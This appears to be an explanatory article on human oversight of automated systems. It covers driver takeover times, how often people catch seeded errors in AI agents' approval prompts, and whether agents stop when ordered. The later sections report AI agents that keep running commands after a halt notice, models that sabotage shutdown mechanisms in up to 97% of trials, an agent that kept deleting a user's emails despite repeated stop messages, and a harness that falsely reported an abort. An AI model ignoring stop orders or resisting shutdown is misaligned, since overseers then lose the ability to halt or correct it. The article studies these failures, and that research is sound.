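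Drivers did better overall when the automation switched off on a schedule, which the researchers attribute to predictability. But on the other drive, it switched off because people were looking away, so their worse performance could be due to surprise, distraction or both. The experiment also doesn't show that drivers need 40 seconds to avoid a crash, since someone can brake for an obstacle long before their steering is smooth. The result matters more when a driver must control the car accurately for the half minute after taking over, such as just before a narrow stretch of roadworks.

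A driver taking back control of a car can at least see the road, but someone taking over from an AI agent may first have to work out what it has done.

### Why the mean misleads

Takeover times are skewed because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take a very long time. These slow responders are the most likely to crash.

Suppose 100 drivers each have 7 seconds before their car reaches an obstacle. The figures below are invented. The last column assumes that drivers need 4 seconds after their first input to steer clear.

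| Number of drivers | Takeover time | First input within 7 seconds? | Time needed to steer clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 s | Yes | 6 s |
| 30 | 4 s | Yes | 8 s |
| 10 | 12 s | No | 16 s |

The mean takeover time is:

**(60 × 2 + 30 × 4 + 10 × 12) ÷ 100 = 3.6 seconds**

The budget is almost twice the mean, yet 10 of the 100 drivers hit the obstacle before doing anything. Another 30 respond before impact but too late to avoid it, so only 60 are safe. A budget of 8 seconds would be enough for 90 drivers, and all 100 would need 16 seconds.

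An actual experiment could make this budget look even better, because the ten slowest drivers would crash before they responded and would have no takeover time to record. The mean for the other 90 is about 2.7 seconds.

Small experiments also tend to miss the slowest people. Many of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues analyzed had about 20 participants. If one driver in a hundred is dangerously slow, a random group of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The average time still gives some information about slow drivers, because times tended to vary more in conditions where the average was longer. But Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show what time budget would be safe.

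Liang and colleagues propose a simple way to include the time needed after the first input:

**Time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer**

One study they cite compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a rate chosen in advance. Across several studies, they subtracted typical takeover times from the recommended time budgets and got an average buffer of 6 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

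That ratio is weak evidence. In eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A team that tests 4 and 7 seconds and finds 7 better will recommend 7, even if 12 would have been better still. The 6-second buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test.

### A rule for automated lane keeping

Regulators still have to decide how much time to allow. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving cars that keep their lane and control their speed without further input from the driver. It covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h, as well as lane changes, according to *ALKS*,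 a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the car has to keep driving after issuing one. The sequence is:

- **At the start:** the car issues the demand and suspends any film or other entertainment on its own displays.
- **Within 4 seconds:** the warning becomes more insistent.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest:** if the driver has not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

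The car may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. It also must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, so the regulation doesn't rely on a distracted driver to avoid a sudden obstacle.

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The demand must therefore come at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 14 seconds and 201 metres.

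If roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings are unexpected, the car must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation requires that the driver have "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but how much time they get depends on the range of the car's sensors.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in the experiments, but much shorter than the slowest times Eriksson and Stanton recorded. The slow drivers matter less here than in my invented example because if a driver misses the deadline, the car stops instead of crashing. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but far less so than hitting an obstacle at full speed.

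The regulation also covers drivers who grab the wheel before they are ready. During a transition demand, putting a hand on the wheel switches the automation off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The regulation does not require this check when the driver holds the wheel and brakes. Even drivers who are watching the road may still need time to regain control of the car. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers on the six-minute schedule kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road and still took 35 to 40 seconds to settle their steering.

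### Does one interval suit every driver?

The main criticism of fixed intervals is that they don't account for what the driver was doing. A driver who has been typing on a phone gets the same 10 seconds as one who has been watching the road. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed interval can suit all drivers and situations, and that cars should adjust it. The suitable interval also depends on speed. One study they cite found that 7 seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

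The regulation partly addresses this criticism. Ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer can allow more. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm this, it must warn the driver and then issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep should therefore get a demand before anything goes wrong on the road.

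But a driver absorbed in a phone blinks and moves normally, and the rule about displays covers only those built into the car. Holding a device was one of the strongest influences on takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Researchers who deliberately let people sleep have given them much longer than 10 seconds to take over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study, the car raised the reclined seat and gave drivers 30 seconds before the car stopped.

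An adaptive system would predict how long each driver needs to take over and then add a buffer. It would base the prediction on cameras, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and traffic information. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment to find the right buffer, with three levels of traffic and three secondary tasks. Giving everyone a very long warning may not work, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. Researchers also disagree about how long is too long. One team tested warnings of 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

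Prediction doesn't solve the problem of slow drivers either. If a car predicts that drivers using a phone need 4 seconds, it will give too little time to one who needs 12, unless it adds a buffer long enough to cover the difference.

An adaptive system also can't warn a driver about an obstacle before its sensors detect it. If they detect one 7 seconds ahead, the car can't give a driver who is reading a newspaper 15 seconds to take over unless it slows down. The manufacturer can also fit sensors with a longer range. Zhang and colleagues recommend better sensors, and would not let drivers use handheld devices where they might have to take over urgently. For situations in which drivers almost never regain stable control in time, some researchers cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* recommend that the car stop without asking the driver to take over.

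## How often do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

Supervisors have to notice a mistake before they can make use of extra time to take over. Researchers measure how often people notice by planting harmless errors in an agent's work. Because they know where these errors are, they can tell right away when a supervisor misses one, whereas it may take weeks to find out whether approving an agent's ordinary work was a mistake.

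Before the test, researchers choose a kind of fault and decide what will count as a catch, such as rejecting a command or repairing the code. People then supervise the agent without knowing where the fault is. The test also has to include work without faults, so that researchers can measure the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

An experiment's design has a large effect on its result. People who know that half the items are faulty search harder than people who expect none to be, and obvious faults are easier to catch than subtle ones. Researchers can also use mistakes that an agent actually made, which are more realistic, but someone has to find them first. Employers can also seed errors during ordinary operation, but the experiments below all took place in test settings.

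### One dangerous command

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

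Only 143 of the 1,053 testers blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as unsafe. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
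|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous prompts that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more others. Each tester faced only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Still, the drop is large and is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts that have always been harmless.

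The experiment probably underestimates how carefully people guard their own work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. With one prompt per person, the experiment can't show whether a few testers read everything or all of them read occasionally. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

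Like Anthropic's study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a low catch rate. Its 303 participants did everyday and professional tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed that the agent was misleading them.

### Approval fatigue

Too many permission requests make people inattentive, which Anthropic and others call "approval fatigue." Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

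A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. The rate is worrying only if an experiment also shows people approving prompts they should have refused.

The same users object much more often to Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference rather than a mistake in the plan, so 39% is not the rate at which users catch mistakes. But it shows that people will object to an agent when they have something they can judge. A plan describes work the user has just asked for, while a permission prompt often shows a single command whose effects the user has to work out.

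*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In one example from the paper, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

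Many people turn off the permission prompts that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A catch rate measured only on the prompts people see therefore overstates how well people are protected, because many users no longer get prompts for the most dangerous actions.

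*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that loosens an agent's permissions because its staff always approve could be mistaking their fatigue for evidence that the agent is safe.

### From checking to repairing

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could all write basic Python. Each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, they had the finished code, a written list of requirements and as much time as they wanted, whereas an approval prompt gives people seconds and a single line of text.

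In each round, one of the agent's first solutions was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly. Code with a silent defect broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing it in. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and refunds, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

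One result was lost, which left 71 cases with a silent defect. Participants resolved 28 (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues coded what people typed and ran, and followed each case through the stages of finding and repairing the defect.

| Stage reached | All 71 cases | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
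| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired it | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Total resolved, including two by other routes | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Most of the loss came between the first and second stages. In 23 cases, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to "check" its own code. When people tested something relevant, they usually got the evidence they needed. In five cases, they had the revealing output but didn't understand what it meant.

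This suggests that people needed to know what to check in the agent's work. Reminding them to check would probably do little, since they already did so in 92% of cases. Programming knowledge seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

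Participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They recognised more of the defects in the second round, although they didn't check more often. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The first-round figure is therefore probably closer to how people perform when nobody has told them about their earlier misses.

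A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct solution came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. This drop resembles the complacency that Parasuraman's laboratory found after a run of reliable automation. The evidence is weak because the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants resolved about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in the round and 40% afterwards.

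The results behind the 39% average also varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's code merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three things that people often mean by oversight:

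- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements or running their own tests.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the fault.

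Someone can run several tests, feel sure of the result and still hand in faulty code. Participants failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their average confidence barely changed in the second round, even though they had seen their earlier results. Asking these programmers whether their code met the requirements would have revealed almost nothing about which solutions were faulty.

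Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, provided that the researchers compared ratings only from the same person. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they resolved. Comparing different people's ratings was much less informative, presumably because people use the rating scale differently.

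Time was a clearer sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair rather than on checking. On the tasks they resolved, they also spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% on the others. They may have been reading or thinking. A company that judged its supervisors by clicks and keystrokes could reward those who catch fewer mistakes.

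Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, but the results were inconsistent. Across all cases, people who resolved a defect fixed their gaze fewer times per minute, 147 compared with 167. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another averaged about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they resolved the defect. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, or faulty code from correct code. These averages cover whole tasks, so they could hide a brief reaction when someone spots a problem. But they don't support the idea that an employer could use an eye tracker or a watch to tell whether a supervisor is overseeing an agent effectively.

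### A clearer display

If people miss an agent's mistakes because they don't know where to look, a better display of its work might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design one for Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions and run errands. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

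Participants in the first study used the existing trace, which lists the agent's steps along with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

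The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a detail such as a price.

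The third study tested a new display built around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong because of real mistakes by the agent, not seeded ones.

The table reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

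| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge an answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With the new display, people who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but those who missed one were more confident. With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. All but the last include zero, and the last only just excludes it.

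Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. The new display therefore improved accuracy only by reducing false alarms.

The green ticks in the new display may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand, following the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A supervisor who relies on such a display is partly relying on the agent to report its own mistakes.

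### Telling good from bad

People can become more accurate without catching more errors, and they can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to separate people's ability to tell good from bad from their general readiness to object. Psychologists developed signal detection theory for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

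The theory assumes that each action looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty actions look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any action more suspicious than some threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. To catch more faults without more false alarms, the reviewer has to get better at telling faulty actions from correct ones.

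The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures that ability as the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. A University of Birmingham guide gives the formula:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound actions equally often has a d′ of zero, however many faults they catch.

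Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for its testers. The nearest substitute is the 3% of permission prompts that people reject in ordinary use. With the 13.6% catch rate, this gives:

**d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8**

That is poor but above zero. The calculation also shows that a low catch rate can come mainly from a reluctance to reject. A reviewer with the same d′ but no bias toward approving or rejecting would catch about 65% of dangerous commands, but would also reject about 35% of safe ones, which few developers would tolerate.

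The d′ of 0.8 is only a rough illustration, because the two rates used to calculate it come from different people doing different tasks. The 3% also includes some prompts that users were right to reject. If the testers would have rejected 1% of safe prompts, their d′ would be about 1.2, and if they would have rejected 10%, it would be about 0.2. The formula also assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound actions, which nobody has established for approval prompts.

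The missing false-alarm rate matters most for interpreting the fall from 17% to 5%. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less inclined to reject items rather than less able to see the faults. If tired reviewers can't tell safe commands from unsafe ones, they need a rest or clearer information. If they can tell them apart but have come to assume that every command is safe, an occasional seeded error might help more. To find out which cause applies, Anthropic would have to compare how often testers rejected safe prompts early and late in a session.

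### An experiment with both rates

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in the same people. Eighty volunteers each approved or rejected 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Many of the faults were not visible in the action itself. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

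Each volunteer used one of four displays. The first described the action briefly, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the file was built from raw invoice rows. The d′ values below are calculated from the pooled results.

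| Display | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

People caught more unsafe actions as the displays improved, but they also rejected more safe ones. If the first group had rejected actions more readily, with the same ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones (d′), they would have caught about 57% of unsafe actions at a false-alarm rate of 14.2%. So about 12 points of the 31-point rise in the catch rate between the first display and the last could come from a greater readiness to reject alone. The rest reflects a better ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

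Most of the improvement came from giving people facts they had lacked. Reorganising the same facts had a less certain effect. After adjustment, people approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often with the fourth display than with the third, but the plausible range was from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such actions with each display.

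This fits the browser-agent study better than it first appears. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had the full trace and could search the web under both conditions, so the new display mainly helped them navigate information they already had. Hossain's results suggest that supplying missing information reliably helps people catch more faults, but neither study shows the same for rearranging information.

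The catch rates in these two studies are far higher than Anthropic's 13.6%, but participants were asked to judge whether an answer was right or an action should go ahead, and half the items were faulty. A developer who is trying to finish something else and sees one dangerous prompt among fifty harmless ones has much less reason to look. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) make the related criticism that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. Hossain and colleagues say future studies should vary how common the violations are.

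### Should software replace approval prompts?

Anthropic concluded that software should approve most actions. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan. Auto mode's classifier spares users most interruptions, and its catch rate did not fall during long sessions.

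Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

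In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The same rough method as before gives a d′ of about 3.6, far above the estimate for the testers. But 52 actions is a small sample, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate.

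In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user knows which, so a user who reads the prompt is well placed to catch this kind of mistake.

Anthropic said in its earlier post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in its August post it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe and that the classifier is an improvement. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and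 he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm.

Others think the low catch rates are a reason to give reviewers better support. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. On this view, Anthropic's experiment tested people with a poor prompt, so it provides little evidence of how well they could do with a good one.

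The experiments give this argument some support, but better prompts take time to read. At the median times in Hossain's study, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the most informative display. People who already click through one-line prompts are unlikely to spend twice as long on each decision, so better prompts are practical only if there are far fewer of them.

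That makes the two proposals more compatible than they look. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software handle the clear cases and sending people the ones it can't settle, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier tests. It would flag about 12 actions, about eight of them dangerous. Someone reviewing only these would have time to read them and good reason to expect problems. The two dangerous actions the classifier missed would never reach a reviewer, and researchers would still have to test whether people catch more faults under this arrangement.

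Asking people to approve every action again would probably not catch many of those misses, since Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. The case for Willison's preference, restricting what agents can access, is strongest here because restrictions work even when nobody is paying attention.

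## When a person intervenes, does the agent change course?

Restricting an agent's access prevents only the faults that someone foresaw. When a supervisor catches any other fault, they have to redirect the agent, and whether this works depends on the agent and its software as well as the supervisor.

Redirection has five steps, which a tester can measure separately.

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| The instruction reaches the agent | Share of instructions that arrive, and how long they take |
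| The current action halts | Time from the command to the agent's last effect, and the number of actions it completes meanwhile |
| The plan changes | Share of tasks in which the agent meets the new goal within a set number of actions |
| The correction persists | Share of later steps that respect it |
| Earlier effects are undone | Share of effects reversed |

To stop an agent permanently, a supervisor has to reach it, halt it and repair any damage. If the agent is going to keep working, its plan also has to change and stay changed.

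### Why Yue's messages failed

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the messages Yue sent while OpenClaw was clearing her inbox. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands.

Yue may have used the wrong words. OpenClaw aborts a run when a message consists only of certain phrases, and readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything". All three of Yue's orders are now stop commands, which suggests that the earlier software treated at least some of them as ordinary conversation.

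An ordinary message is a poor way to stop an agent. By default, OpenClaw now adds the message to the run the next time it queries the model, so the message can't interrupt a command already in progress. The user has to ask separately to end a process that the agent has started in the background.

It is unclear whether Yue lost the emails permanently. Wang and colleagues describe more than 200 as irreversibly deleted, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. At least one command in the screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

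### How often do interventions fail?

Wang and colleagues looked for failures like Yue's in two public collections of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked these against the linked news reports, kept 695, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. An incident could belong to more than one kind. Four kinds concern what happens after an error.

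| Kind of failure | Incidents | User involved in each step | Agent led the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone can see the error but has no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone intervenes but does not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected cannot undo or repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

In most of the 25 failed interventions in the third row, the system carried on even though the user pushed back. Many systems in the study were chatbots. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for instance, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they rejected them. The other 17 cases are closer to the supervision of AI agents. They include Yue's case and one in which an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending out technicians while staff were trying to stop it.

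An intervention failed in 42 of the 695 publicly reported failures, or 6%. This is not the rate at which interventions fail. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how often people intervened, including the times the agent stopped and nobody reported it. Press coverage also favours severe cases and consumer products, and companies rarely publicise the failures they catch themselves.

Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those eligible. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of the counts. Experiments can produce rates because the researchers decide when to intervene and count every attempt.

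### Ordering an agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents run a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it must issue no more commands. The notice was a message in the conversation in half the trials and appeared at the end of a command's output in the other half.

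Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of the 40 trials. After the notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining check. They acknowledged the notice in all 20 trials where it came as a message, though often only after finishing the work, and never when it appeared in a command's output.

How often the agent stopped varied by model. With the notice in the output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. In a later test with simulated tools, six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. When the harness detected the notice and ended the run itself, the agent stopped in all 120 trials. Munirathinam points out that the design guaranteed this result, because the model never got another turn.

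These experiments probably make agents look less obedient than they are. Attackers hide instructions in command output, so a model has good reason to ignore an order that appears there. Only 20 trials delivered the order as a message, and they covered two models that are old by late-2026 standards. Finishing the task also did no harm. Still, the trials show that an agent can acknowledge an order without obeying it, and that compliance has to be measured separately for each model.

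Munirathinam describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues (2025) warned models that their environment would shut down before they could finish a task. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's messages.

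### Software that reports a stop too early

Letting the harness end the run solves the problem only if the harness halts the work. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the researchers pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program, during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and took effect. Timing the stop by that message would have given a delay of almost zero instead of up to 30 seconds. Testers therefore have to time a stop by the agent's last effect.

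Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four conditions that a tester can check:

- While a run is paused for approval, none of its effects occur.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a run does not repeat an action.
- Once the software reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further effects occur.

Khan tested six widely used frameworks (software kits for building agents), and none met all the conditions that applied to it. The five that can ask for approval before an action shared a fault. If an agent requested two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a rejection could not undo it.

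In live runs on tasks that Khan wrote, this happened 215 times in 1,200. The fault did not appear on a more realistic set of customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. The fault is well established, but nobody knows how often it matters in everyday use.

A single successful stop proves little, because the result can depend on what the agent was doing at that moment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends ordering a stop during each phase of a run, including while the model is generating text, while an approval prompt is open and in the middle of a tool call. It also recommends repeating the test 30 times in the phases most prone to timing errors.

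### A stop that takes 45 seconds

Suppose an agent is sending customers an email with the wrong price, one every 20 seconds, and nobody can recall an email once it has gone. The supervisor notices and orders a stop, which takes 45 seconds to issue and apply. The average number of further emails is:

**45 ÷ 20 = 2.25**

The number of emails sent after the supervisor notices depends on when they notice. If they notice just after an email has gone out, two more follow, at 20 and 40 seconds. If they notice 3 seconds before the next one, three more follow, at 3, 23 and 43 seconds. If they notice at a random moment, there is a 75% chance of two more emails and a 25% chance of three.

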